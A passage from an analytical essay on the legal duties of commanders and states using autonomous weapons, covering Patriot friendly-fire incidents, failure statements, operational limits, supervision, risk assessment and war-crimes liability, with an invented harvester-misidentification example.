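Hawley recounts that before Patriot entered service in 1984, he worked on studies suggesting that its automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it coped badly with ambiguous situations. The Army's first instructions told units not to use that mode. In the 1991 war, however, Patriot needed it to engage Scuds, and the Army came home confident despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper urging caution in 1992, but it changed nothing. Later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incident. After the shootdowns, a technical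 specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Hawley's account calls for some caution because he turns out to be right in it, although the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust. He also admits that specialists in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how many. Crews could not have learned from his paper that a descending Tornado would look like a missile, but it could have given their superiors a reason to teach them to question the software.

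Summary scores could have hidden the problem as well. Each figure below is an accurate summary of the same war.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Enemy ballistic missiles engaged, out of those that threatened areas Patriot was defending | 9 of 9 |
| Patriot engagements directed at friendly aircraft or a false track | 2 of 11 |
| Coalition flights that ended in a Patriot shootdown | 2 in about 41,000 |

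The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, and the first figure supports that. A crew deciding how far to trust a missile symbol need something closer to the second figure. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable rate, but a commander who heard only the first figure would have had no reason to doubt the system.

After a Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force's immediate response was to bar Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations in 2004. The Defense Science Board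 asked for protected return routes, repairs to Mode 4 and more operator control.

The US Army added more checks before firing and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, it had not lengthened training substantially, and its personnel system still reassigned operators before they became proficient. Tests of new Patriot software still produced mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no figures for these mistakes, so it is hard to say how much the reforms achieved.

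### When the commander has to ask

Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, set out what states and lawyers think a user of an autonomous weapon must know. They drew on states' submissions to the treaty talks and on a workshop with 27 legal experts. Participants thought users should know at least:

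- what kinds of people or objects the weapon could attack in the area and time chosen
- what influences whether and when it attacks
- how the surroundings could affect it
- how and when the user can intervene
- the facts needed to judge whether the attack is lawful
- the risk of errors, malfunctions and mistaken identity.

Known failures clearly fall under the last item, and usually under the third as well. Several participants thought that users have no legal duty to understand in depth how programmers built the weapon, and that requiring this would be impractical. The August commander has to know that the weapon can mistake harvesters for carriers in low sun, but not which part of the software causes the error.

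The law sets no maximum failure rate and does not demand certainty, but the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Protocol I holds that an attacker who has even "slight doubt" about a target must seek more information. Bruun and colleagues suggest starting from this rule but leave open how it applies to autonomous weapons. Unlike a gunner, the August commander has no object in front of her at launch, so she can only doubt whether the munitions will recognise what they meet. If she has reason to doubt that they can tell a harvester from a carrier, the sensible reading is that she must seek more information before launching over a harvest, as far as time permits.

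A commander can rely on a weapon review's finding about the weapon and, normally, on its account of the test conditions, but the review does not cover the attack she is planning. She may never see the review. However, Article 82 of Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, and her adviser could ask for the review's conditions.

Even a commander who has read a favourable review should ask further questions if:

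- she plans to use the weapon outside the conditions that the review or manual describes
- the software has changed since the trials
- another unit has reported a strike that nobody can explain
- a warning uses a phrase such as "very long run times" without giving a number.

The duty falls most heavily on people who have time to act on it. The Patriot crew could not have investigated the software's criteria in one minute, but the officers who sent the battery to Kuwait could have asked beforehand how it would distinguish a returning aircraft from a missile. If headquarters refuses to release a secret test report, it can still tell the August commander to keep the munitions away from harvesters in the evening, which is more useful to her than the report.

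### Knowledge elsewhere in the armed forces

Suppose the testers knew about the harvesters, the commander asked about farm machinery, and headquarters found nothing in its files. Whether the testers' knowledge counts against her depends partly on when a wrongful strike counts as an accident. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that an unintended incident does not violate international humanitarian law if at least two conditions are met. The incident must result from a malfunction, error or mistake that no one intended or foresaw, and the party to the conflict must have taken enough care. They add that the exact standard of care is unclear.

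The state would struggle to meet either condition. Its own testers had foreseen the strike, and a state that loses a warning in its files has hardly taken enough care. The commander is in a better position because she used the sources available to her, and the reasonable commander standard does not treat her as if she had read a file that nobody would show her.

Judging commanders only by what they were told would reward an army for keeping them ignorant if their ignorance also protected the state. Holding the testers' knowledge against the state would instead put pressure on the people who can open the test files, which the commander does not control. The proportionality rule leaves room for this because it does not specify whose expectation of harm counts. On that reading, a launch could breach the state's obligations even though the commander had done nothing wrong. The reading is open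 to dispute, and states have not settled the point.

Other officers may be less well protected. The United States has said at the treaty talks that different people within a command carry out different precautions, and that a commander with authority over the necessary resources may be the one who decides whether a precaution is feasible. If the staff officer who drew the boundaries of the August area had read the test log, his knowledge would count against him because he helped plan the attack. The state also has a duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally, not just in individual attacks. A state that leaves a known failure out of its units' manuals arguably breaches that duty before anyone launches a munition.

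### A maker's public warning

The maker may also warn users publicly. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company whose Claude models the American military was using for tasks including intelligence analysis and operational planning. In February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make its systems more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted.

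The department wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (ARY News, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). The under secretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting to personally control the military (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Neither reply is evidence about how reliable the models are.

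The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted its military business, and the company sued. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* describes a California judge's temporary order against the label in March. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* covers her later finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different rule. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's holding that the label depended on what Anthropic does, not its reasons. The courts decided these cases under retaliation and procurement law, so the rulings do not settle whether the models are reliable enough for weapons.

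Amodei's warning gave the department notice that reliability was a concern. If the department built a Claude model into an autonomous weapon that then killed civilians by mistake, it could not claim that nobody had raised the issue. The warning matters less for a battalion commander. Her loitering munition may carry a small program that only recognises vehicles, and a warning about frontier systems does not cover that. If the munition does use a frontier model to choose targets, she has reason to ask how it performed in trials, and good results in the conditions she faces could resolve the concern. She cannot learn from the warning which objects or weather to avoid, because Amodei named no particular failure mode.

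If every general warning made a launch unlawful, makers could protect themselves by attaching one to every product, and commanders would soon stop reading them. A warning deserves more weight when it is specific, or when the maker loses business by giving it. Anthropic's warning put a valuable relationship at risk, which makes it more credible, but the company was also arguing for limits on military use. The warning describes the models of February 2026, so a later model would need its own evidence.

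### A usable statement of failures

A commander needs more detail than Amodei's general warning gives, but less than the engineers' full log. For the harvester fault, that might look like the following example, whose details are invented.

| Entry | What it says about the harvester fault |
|---|---|
| Version | Recognition software 4.2, at the confidence threshold set by the factory |
| Failure | The munition takes a combine harvester for an armoured carrier and dives at it |
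| Conditions | Low sun, with the harvester's engine hot |
| Frequency | 20 wrong dives in 25 encounters in those conditions; none in 40 at midday |
| Gaps in testing | Other large farm machines in low sun; harvesters in heavy dust |
| Instruction | Do not launch over working farms in the evening |
| Sign of trouble | On the video feed, a wide cutting bar at the front of the target |
| Contact and expiry | A duty engineer's number; the entry lapses at the next software update |

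"Recognition may deteriorate in poor light" would also be true, but it would have made few people think of harvesters. The frequency entry needs both numbers because "20 wrong dives" alone could describe a rare fault or a near certainty. The 40 midday encounters without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 7 per cent (3 divided by the number of trials). Knowing the gaps in testing helps the commander judge when to ask for more information, even though nobody has found a failure there.

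If a munition had 300 such entries, the commander's staff would need a way to sort them. They could enter the place, date, hours and target, and receive only the entries that apply. The army could omit from this version the technical causes that would most help an enemy build decoys, provided the instruction remained clear.

A signature on the statement would show only that the commander had received it. Seniority is also poor evidence of understanding. In the naval experiment that Heller describes, experience hardly helped, although the experiment did not measure whether officers trust targeting software too much.

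A better check would give commanders perhaps twenty launch plans before they receive the weapon. Some would run into a listed failure, others would enter conditions that nobody had tested, and the rest would be sound. The commanders would say which launches they would approve, change or refuse, and how many wrong strikes they expected from each. Examiners could compare those answers with trial results. The examiners would also have to count the sound launches that a commander refused, because someone who refused everything would catch every bad plan. Hawley also warns that operators who trust an automated defence too little may be overwhelmed by a mass missile attack.

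The plans should include events that the training has not rehearsed, since Patriot crews still made mistakes when tests departed from the script. Commanders should repeat the exercise after a major software change, and new commanders should complete it before launching anything. The exercise should also cover the weapon's modes. By asking before the war, an examiner could have found out which of Patriot's tactical directors did not know what a battery in automatic mode would do if they ordered its launchers to ready.

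## Whether limits and settings can make up for missing knowledge

Failure statements and examinations can only deal with failures that somebody has found. A commander could guard against the rest by limiting where, when and against what her weapon operates, just as a fuse limits the damage from a faulty appliance even if nobody knew which appliance would fail. On this middle view, she may launch without knowing every way the weapon could fail, as long as those limits keep the consequences of any failure within the law.

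### Limiting what a failure can do

Boulanin and colleagues conclude that an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully only if someone can reliably foresee whether its effects would break the rules, limit its operation as the rules require, and trace the results back to the people responsible. The first requirement concerns only the lawfulness of the effects, so it does not rule out a commander who cannot say what her munitions will do in every situation but has made sure that nothing they might do would kill a civilian.

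A commander can put an upper limit on the expected number of wrong strikes without knowing how likely each failure is. Suppose the munitions assess n₁ civilian objects of one kind and strike each with probability p₁, n₂ of another kind with probability p₂, and so on. If there are enough munitions, the expected number of wrong strikes is n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …. An undiscovered failure means that one of these probabilities is far higher than anyone believes. But no probability can exceed 1, so the total cannot exceed the number of civilian objects within reach. If the commander knows that there are none, the total is zero whatever the probabilities are.

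The American CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, came close to this. Anchored in deep water, it listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile one. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, considers the risk of a wrong strike extremely low because there were no civilian objects under the sea, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The arrangement relied on the sonar for little more than telling ships from submarines.

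The Pentagon was more cautious about LOCAAS, a loitering weapon it developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about four times the area of the August launch) and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of striking the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or flight time grew.

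Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and the time until somebody steps in. A self-driving car on a closed track may have the same faults as one in a crowded street, but its damage potential is much lower.

The August commander could limit the damage her munitions might do without knowing about the harvester problem. She could shrink the area from forty square kilometres to one wood where a reconnaissance drone had seen carriers and no civilians, wait until the farmers had gone home, cut the time from two hours to half an hour, and have an operator watch. If her information about the wood was good, that launch would be easy to defend, even though the munitions would still mistake a harvester for a carrier if they met one. She would need to know who is in the wood and who might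 drive into it, rather than how the software might fail, which she cannot know.

However, a limit that only reduces the number of wrong strikes is not enough, because the ban on indiscriminate attacks has no minimum number of victims. Six munitions cannot burn more than six farm vehicles, but the commander could not defend an attack by pointing out that it would stop at six. To help her comply with the ban, a limit has to change what the munitions are likely to hit.

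People who favour limits disagree about which ones should be compulsory. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. It would also confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and require supervision as far as feasible. Work's CNAS paper proposes seven looser principles. They require whoever authorises the weapon to know enough about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. Once a human has deliberately decided to carry out a lawful attack, they allow the weapon to complete it within its authorised bounds without further oversight. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* argues that responsible design and control measures can keep such weapons within the law.

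### What each measure contains

The table shows how the main measures would apply to a launch like the one in August. The cap on strikes is one of the ICRC's limits on scale.

| Measure | Failures it contains | What the commander must know | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping civilians out of the area | Any confusion of a civilian object with a target, whatever the cause | That the area is empty and will stay empty | Troops to clear and watch it; the enemy may notice |
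| Shortening the mission | Changes after launch, such as new traffic | When people come and go | More munitions that find nothing |
| Capping the number of strikes | Repetition of the same error | How many strikes the mission needs | Some targets survive |
| Restricting target types | Confusion with civilian objects that resemble the excluded types | What else resembles the remaining types | Supply trucks and infantry escape |
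| Raising the confidence threshold | Errors with low scores | How errors and real targets score in her conditions | Missed targets |
| Supervision with an abort command | Errors that a person can see in time | How long a dive lasts and what a false match looks like | Operators, and a radio link |
| Self-deactivation | Strikes after the mission has ended | When the mission ends, and how often the mechanism fails | Lost munitions |
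| Backup systems | The failure of one component | Whether the same cause could disable both | Weight, power and money |

Keeping civilians out of the area is the most effective limit against failures that nobody has diagnosed. But a commander can rarely clear land that the enemy holds, so she usually has to find a place or time with no civilians present. If enemy troops live among civilians, there may be no such place.

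Shortening the flight reduces civilian exposure less than proportionally, because some vehicles are already in the area at launch. If 20 civilian vehicles are there at launch and 60 more arrive each hour, a two-hour flight exposes 140 of them and a half-hour flight exposes 50, so cutting the time by three-quarters cuts the exposure by about two-thirds. The time of day may matter more, since half an hour at dusk, when every harvester is heading home, could be worse than two hours at midnight. A shorter flight also would not prevent a fault that appears with the first vehicle the munition meets.

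A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in half an hour, so no practical ring of empty land around the wood would keep it out for the whole flight. The commander therefore also needs someone watching the roads and a way to stop the munitions.

Restricting target types works best when few civilian objects resemble the permitted targets. The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, whose legal status is also more stable than a borrowed truck's. It would ban autonomous attacks on people. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may look to a sensor like one raising it to fire, and even a white flag means surrender to some states and a wish to talk to others. The August munitions already satisfy the rule on objects, because an armoured carrier is military by nature. The harvester's driver still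 died because the rule governs what the commander is aiming at, and the harvester matched the target profile.

### Limits that the state sets in advance

A state can also fix the conditions of use before any commander receives the weapon. Jonathan Kwik's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (Lieber Institute, 2024), a summary of his book, proposes that programmers, reviewers and commanders agree on an "Intended Operational Environment", such as "medium-to-low-density towns and suburbs, against regular forces, daytime, no extreme weather". A commander who stayed within those conditions could rely on the reviewers' legal assessment.

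Kwik's reason is that small oddities can make software fail even if it otherwise works well. Even a very experienced commander would not know that a reflection from a stained-glass window could make her weapon glitch. He therefore makes the state responsible for supplying the description of the environment, the accuracy figures and the training, because the commander cannot change the weapon's reliability at the front. She decides whether to use it in the situation before her, with the help of flowcharts in which several paths end in an instruction to reject its use.

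This would improve on a manual that gives an error rate without mentioning spring roads. But a description limits failures only if the tests covered the conditions it includes. A wheat field at twenty to eight on a clear August evening arguably fits "Open farmland, against regular forces, daytime, no extreme weather". If the testers never tested the weapon during a harvest, the commander could follow the description exactly and still burn the harvester. The description would give her good grounds for believing that the launch was safe, which matters for judging her, but it would not protect the driver. He would be better protected if it also listed the objects and seasons missing from the trials.

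### Raising the confidence threshold

Raising the confidence threshold seems an obvious response to uncertainty. How well it works depends on which errors the weapon makes.

Suppose a larger operation than the August launch covers an area with 20 military and 400 civilian vehicles. The software assesses each vehicle once, and there are enough munitions to strike every match. At setting A, the weapons strike 90 per cent of the military vehicles and 1 per cent of the civilian ones. At setting B, which has a higher threshold, they strike 60 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Moving from A to B reduces the expected military strikes from 18 to 12 and the expected civilian strikes from 4 to 0.4, which looks like an excellent trade.

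Suppose that 40 of the civilian vehicles have loads on their roofs, such as ladders or rolled carpets, and that nobody tested the software on these. Half the time, it mistakes such a load for a mounted weapon and gives it a high score. That adds 40 × 0.5 = 20 civilian strikes under each setting, while the other 360 add 3.6 under A and 0.36 under B.

| Expected result | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
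| Military vehicles struck | 18 | 12 |
| Civilian vehicles struck, without the roof loads | 4 | 0.4 |
| Civilian vehicles struck, with the roof loads | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Civilian share of all strikes, with the roof loads | 57% | 63% |

The higher threshold now saves about three civilian vehicles out of 24. But a slightly larger share of the remaining strikes hit civilian vehicles, because the higher threshold rejects real targets while still accepting vehicles with roof loads. If the force had only six munitions and each searched until it found a match, setting A would strike about 3.4 civilian vehicles and setting B, the more cautious one, about 3.8.

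A threshold removes matches with low scores, such as a distant tractor that weakly matches a target. It does not remove a civilian vehicle that scores as well as a real target. The score measures how closely an object resembles what the software was trained to detect, and under distribution shift a carpet on a vehicle's roof may resemble it very closely. To exclude vehicles with roof loads, the commander would have to raise the threshold until the munitions also rejected most military vehicles.

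Limits on exposure reduce errors caused by roof loads just as they reduce any other error. With vehicles spread evenly, halving the area would halve the strikes on civilians to about 12 under setting A, even if no one knew what caused them. It would also halve the strikes on military targets, so 57 per cent of all strikes would still hit civilians. Like halving the area, limiting the force to six strikes would reduce the harm without making the attack any more discriminate.

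Removing civilians from the area, by contrast, leaves the military vehicles where they are. If 380 of the 400 civilian vehicles had gone, and only two of the remaining 20 had roof loads, setting A would strike 18 military vehicles and about one civilian vehicle. But if the army had emptied the area by ordering people to leave, the last 20 vehicles might belong to families still tying mattresses to their roofs. If all 20 carried loads, the munitions would strike about 10 of them. So exposure limits can work without a diagnosis, but only where civilians are reliably absent. If a few remain, the commander again needs to know how the software treats them.

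### Supervision and the abort command

A person watching the video feed can catch an error that nobody predicted, because people and software tend to make different mistakes. Suppose operators in the roof-load example abort 70 per cent of the wrong dives and 5 per cent of the right ones. Under setting A, civilian strikes fall from about 24 to 7, and one fewer military target is hit. The higher threshold saved fewer civilians and reduced the number of military targets hit by six.

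Those figures assume that the operators have time to look. Scharre identifies two sources of delay, the radio link and the time the operator takes to realise that something has gone wrong. If a dive lasts ten seconds and the operator needs seven to recognise the harvester, decide and send the command, he can stop a single munition with three seconds to spare. If a second munition dives two seconds after the first, he can probably save only one driver. A shared fault makes overlapping dives more likely, because all six munitions may find harvesters within the same few minutes.

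Operators can fail even when they have enough time. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) lists three causes from earlier research: ignorance of how the system works, too much trust in it, and too little awareness of the surroundings. The third is a particular danger in the August launch because the operator sees what the munition's camera shows, so dust that hides the cutting bar from the software also hides it from him. A second view, perhaps from a reconnaissance drone, would help him more than a larger screen.

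In his CNAS paper, Work argues against requiring supervision in every case. His example is the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle. They strike within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. He warns that a strict supervision rule could lead commanders to use unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

The objection is sound for that bomb, but a person has already chosen the group of vehicles it will attack, and its warheads cover at most about 15 acres. The August munitions search an area more than 600 times as large for targets that nobody has chosen, and someone could watch them for two hours. An operator adds less when the flight is shorter and the area is smaller.

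In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of human control by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. They would allow exceptions only where states have agreed on them internationally. The CAPTOR mine might qualify for such an exception. The rule could deprive armies of some useful weapons while states argued, but it would stop an army from treating its own ignorance as a reason to relax human control.

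The law on precautions supports the same conclusion. According to the ICRC, a commander cannot excuse a lack of supervision by saying that her weapon is too fast to supervise. If another weapon would let a person stop a mistaken strike, and using it is feasible, she may have to choose it.

### Self-deactivation, backups and the example of mines

An operator who loses contact with a munition can no longer stop it. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves if their users cannot supervise them and switch them off. It also wants these weapons to have a backup that makes them inert once they no longer serve their military purpose.

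States have long had such rules for mines. In 1907, they agreed that certain sea mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines added rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine may stay active. Under its technical annex, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With their backup deactivation feature included, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

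Of 1,000 such mines, up to 100 could survive the first mechanism, so the backup may fail in at most one of those 100. The backup can be this reliable if it depends on something running out, such as the battery that powers the fuse. A loitering munition has a similar limit, because it has to land when its energy runs out. But it may land with a live warhead, so the army must also check that the fuse no longer works.

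By 1997, a large majority of states had decided that restrictions on anti-personnel mines were not enough and agreed to ban them. Anti-vehicle mines are still mostly restricted rather than banned. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts from its ban weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition seeks a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The CBU-105 would not qualify because it has 40 warheads.

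The history of mines offers some support to both sides. Limits on time and number can survive in law for decades, so they are not hopelessly vague. But fences and monitoring depend on soldiers, who may leave the mines behind when the front moves. A munition that flies for two hours is easier to limit in duration than a mine that lasts for years, but harder to limit in another respect because it searches for targets instead of staying in one place. The mine precedent is therefore most relevant to self-deactivation and least relevant to target recognition.

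A backup recognition program also does little good if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each munition carried two programs and attacked only when both found a match. If their errors were independent, both would mistake a roof load for a weapon in a quarter of cases, compared with half for one program alone. Civilian strikes under setting A would fall from about 24 to 10, and military strikes from 18 to about 16. But if engineers had trained both programs on the same pictures, both might mistake the same carpets for weapons, and the backup would save almost no one. A radar backup that mistook only one load in 20 for a weapon could reduce civilian strikes to about one. Before relying on a backup, the commander needs to know how differently it works from the first program.

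### When safeguards fail

A safeguard is itself a piece of equipment or a procedure, so it can fail too. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 was apparently meant as a safeguard, but it contributed to the loss of the F-18.

An abort command needs a radio link. Work says that a link would have addressed the concern about LOCAAS, but at extra cost and with new vulnerabilities. An enemy might jam the link, use it to locate the operator or send false commands through it. The designers also have to decide whether a munition carries on or stops when the link fails. By jamming the link, an enemy can cut off the supervisor if the munition carries on, or protect his carriers if it stops. Where civilians may be present, stopping is safer, but the army has to accept that some attacks will fail.

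A software boundary depends on the munition calculating its position correctly. If false satellite signals shift the calculated position by three kilometres, the boundary shifts by the same distance, and the area inside it may then include a village. A limit that does not rely on the calculated position, such as too little fuel to reach the village, would still hold.

Stopping one strike can also lead to another. If a munition breaks off its dive at a carrier to spare the family in a nearby farmhouse and resumes its search, it may mistake a harvester for a target and endanger the driver. Sending the munition to an empty field and disarming it would avoid this, but every abort would use up a munition.

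Safeguards can also lead people to take more risk. If an operator prevents 70 per cent of wrong strikes, but the commander accepts an area with four times as many civilian vehicles, the expected harm rises by a fifth (0.3 × 4 = 1.2). The ICRC holds that features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. The commander still needs to check the fields before launch, even with an operator watching the feed.

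### Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Once the commander has set limits, she must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and her state must decide which risks to let her take. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They break risk into a hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the response that could reduce the harm.

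In the August launch, the hazard is a munition that misreads vehicles, and the exposure is the traffic on the farms. The driver is vulnerable because he sits in a noisy cab and has had no warning. The response includes the boundary, the time limit and the abort command. These elements can make one another worse, which a checklist that scored each one separately would not show. For example, dust may mislead the camera and also hide the harvester from the operator, increasing the hazard and weakening the response.

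The method then places the risk on a grid of likelihood and severity and compares it with the community's "risk appetite", the amount of risk the community will accept in pursuit of its aims. Blanchard and colleagues mention a similar framework, the British safety principle that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. It classes a risk as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable.

This approach has advantages over asking whether a weapon is "predictable". Blanchard and colleagues treat predictability as a matter of degree and accept that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do only negligible harm. They also consider the quality of the evidence behind an estimate, which they call "background knowledge". An error rate of 0.1 per cent measured on spring roads would occupy the same square of the grid as the same rate measured during a harvest, but only the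 harvest figure should reassure the commander in August.

The grid still requires a likelihood, and nobody has one for an undiscovered failure. Suppose officials in the roof-load example think there is a 10 per cent chance that the weapon has some hidden fault of that size. Under setting B, the expected number of civilian strikes is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 20.4 = 2.4, six times the figure from the tests. The case in which the fault exists contributes 85 per cent of that total. If they put the chance at 1 per cent, the total is 0.6. The better the engineers tune the weapon against known errors, the more the total depends on the officials' guess about hidden ones. The calculation is still useful because it stops people from treating 0.4 as the whole risk.

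A community's appetite for risk also cannot override the law, so an indiscriminate attack remains illegal even if a government finds the expected number of deaths tolerable. It is also unclear whose appetite should count. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of many interested parties to decide, and acknowledge how hard it would be to define the relevant community for the whole world. The harvester driver, who may be a citizen of the enemy state, bears the risk but is unlikely to be included in that forum.

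Kwik's more modest chart in the Lieber Institute article compares the advantages of using AI for a mission with the difficulty of using it lawfully, so that commanders do not choose an autonomous weapon because it is new. If a drone with a human pilot could destroy the same carriers that evening, the August launch would score badly without anyone having to estimate an unknown fault.

The commander can also avoid the guess by asking what would happen if the software were wrong about the most common civilian object in the area. In the wood at night, there might be nothing civilian within reach. Over the August fields, up to six harvesters could burn. This check is stricter than the proportionality rule, which concerns expected harm rather than the worst case, so failing it would not make a launch unlawful. Failing it would mean that the launch depends on the software being right, and that she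 needs either evidence from a harvest or a different plan.

### Trials of the limits themselves

Armies usually test whether a weapon finds its targets. To rely on limits, they also have to test whether those limits hold when the weapon fails. Each limit needs its own test, with a pass mark set beforehand.

| Measure | Trial | Sign that it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping civilians out | Observers count vehicles in areas that commanders have declared empty | They find vehicles that the commander's staff missed |
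| Boundary | A hostile team sends false satellite signals | Munitions cross the real line |
| Confidence threshold | Testers raise it step by step at unfamiliar sites | Wrong matches stop falling while missed targets keep rising |
| Abort command | Operators watch several feeds for two hours without knowing when a wrong dive will come | They react too late, or abort too many good dives |
| Self-deactivation | Engineers try it in the cold, after hard landings and with damaged batteries | Live warheads remain |

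The threshold trial would have exposed the roof loads if any of the sites had them. The calculation for failure-free tests applies to self-deactivation, so an army that wants an upper bound of one failure in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Trials that test one condition at a time can miss combinations, such as a jammed link during a dust storm. The most direct test of the middle view would therefore deliberately make the recognition software fail. Engineers would load inert munitions with a version of the software that treats every vehicle as a target, and a commander would plan launches with all her usual limits. Remotely driven cars would use the nearby roads as local people do, and some would take wrong turns.

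If the munitions hit a car in three of 20 launches, the limits depended on the software, and the army would have to find out how the cars got in. If they hit none in 20, the chance of hitting one in such a launch could still be as high as about 14 per cent. But that is the chance when the software is wrong about everything, and a real fault would usually affect far fewer vehicles. A commander who knew that 20 launches like hers had hit no cars could say much more about the safety of the wood than one who knew only that her munitions had found 98 per cent of their targets.

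## Who is legally responsible when an unforeseen failure kills civilians

An army can thoroughly test its munitions, manuals and limits and still kill a civilian through a failure that nobody had identified. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for harm from a technical fault that no one could have specifically anticipated. But people who launch autonomous systems know that all such systems fail, so they arguably have grounds to anticipate harm, even if they don't know when or how it will happen. Spazian and colleagues call this the "known unknowns" paradox.

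The paradox arises because people can describe the same event more or less precisely. Before the August launch, nobody had predicted that a low sun and a hot engine would make a munition dive at a harvester, but anyone could have predicted that a munition might hit something civilian. Over enough launches, some failure was practically certain. Whether the driver's death was foreseeable depends on which description the law uses.

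Criminal liability mostly depends on whether the defendant foresaw the harm, not the mechanism that caused it. A man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road cannot escape conviction because he did not know which car he would hit. Likewise, the commander's never having heard of the harvester problem is not a defence by itself. But a prosecutor would have to show that she foresaw a serious risk to civilians, and her knowledge that all weapons sometimes fail does not establish how large the risk was. If her only figure was the 2 per cent error rate from the tests, she had reason to expect about 0.12 wrong strikes on average, much as a gunner expects an occasional faulty fuse.

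Knowing that a weapon could fail in some way matters more for what a state must do beforehand. A government that knows its weapons have undiscovered faults has reason to keep testing, keep records and set money aside for victims. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) warned that the usual ways of ensuring responsibility may not effectively manage the hazards of unpredictable weapons. The warning applies most clearly to criminal law, which depends on personal guilt.

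### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines how the law on war crimes and state responsibility would apply to such weapons. The table applies the mental states discussed in that paper to the harvester case and compares the approaches of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) and the International Criminal Court (ICC), created by a treaty called the Rome Statute.

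| Mental state | In the August launch | ICTY | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | She wants the munitions to hit harvesters | Enough | Enough |
| Near-certainty | She knows they will hit harvesters and launches anyway | Enough | Enough |
| Recklessness | She knows there is a serious risk and takes it without justification | Enough | Probably not enough |
| Negligence | She fails to ask a question that a careful commander would have asked | Not enough | Not enough |
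| No fault | She asks, and nobody could have told her | Not enough | Not enough |

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person generally commits a crime only with intent and knowledge. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the *Lubanga* case in 2014, the ICC's appeal judges interpreted that phrase as virtual certainty. Many scholars conclude that Article 30 excludes recklessness. Others argue that the separate word "intentionally", in the article on war crimes, may also cover someone who foresees a likely harm and accepts it. Case Matrix Network also says the wording of the crime of attacking protected buildings suggests that recklessness may not be enough.

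The ICTY applied a lower standard to Stanislav Galić, the general whose forces besieged Sarajevo and sniped at and shelled its inhabitants for almost two years. According to ICTY's *Trial Chambers*, a summary of its case law, a person who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", but mere negligence is not enough. ICTY's *Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) reports that the judges sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The appeal judges later raised the sentence to life. The case establishes that recklessness can be enough, but gives little guidance on how small a risk counts as reckless when the attacker is aiming at soldiers.

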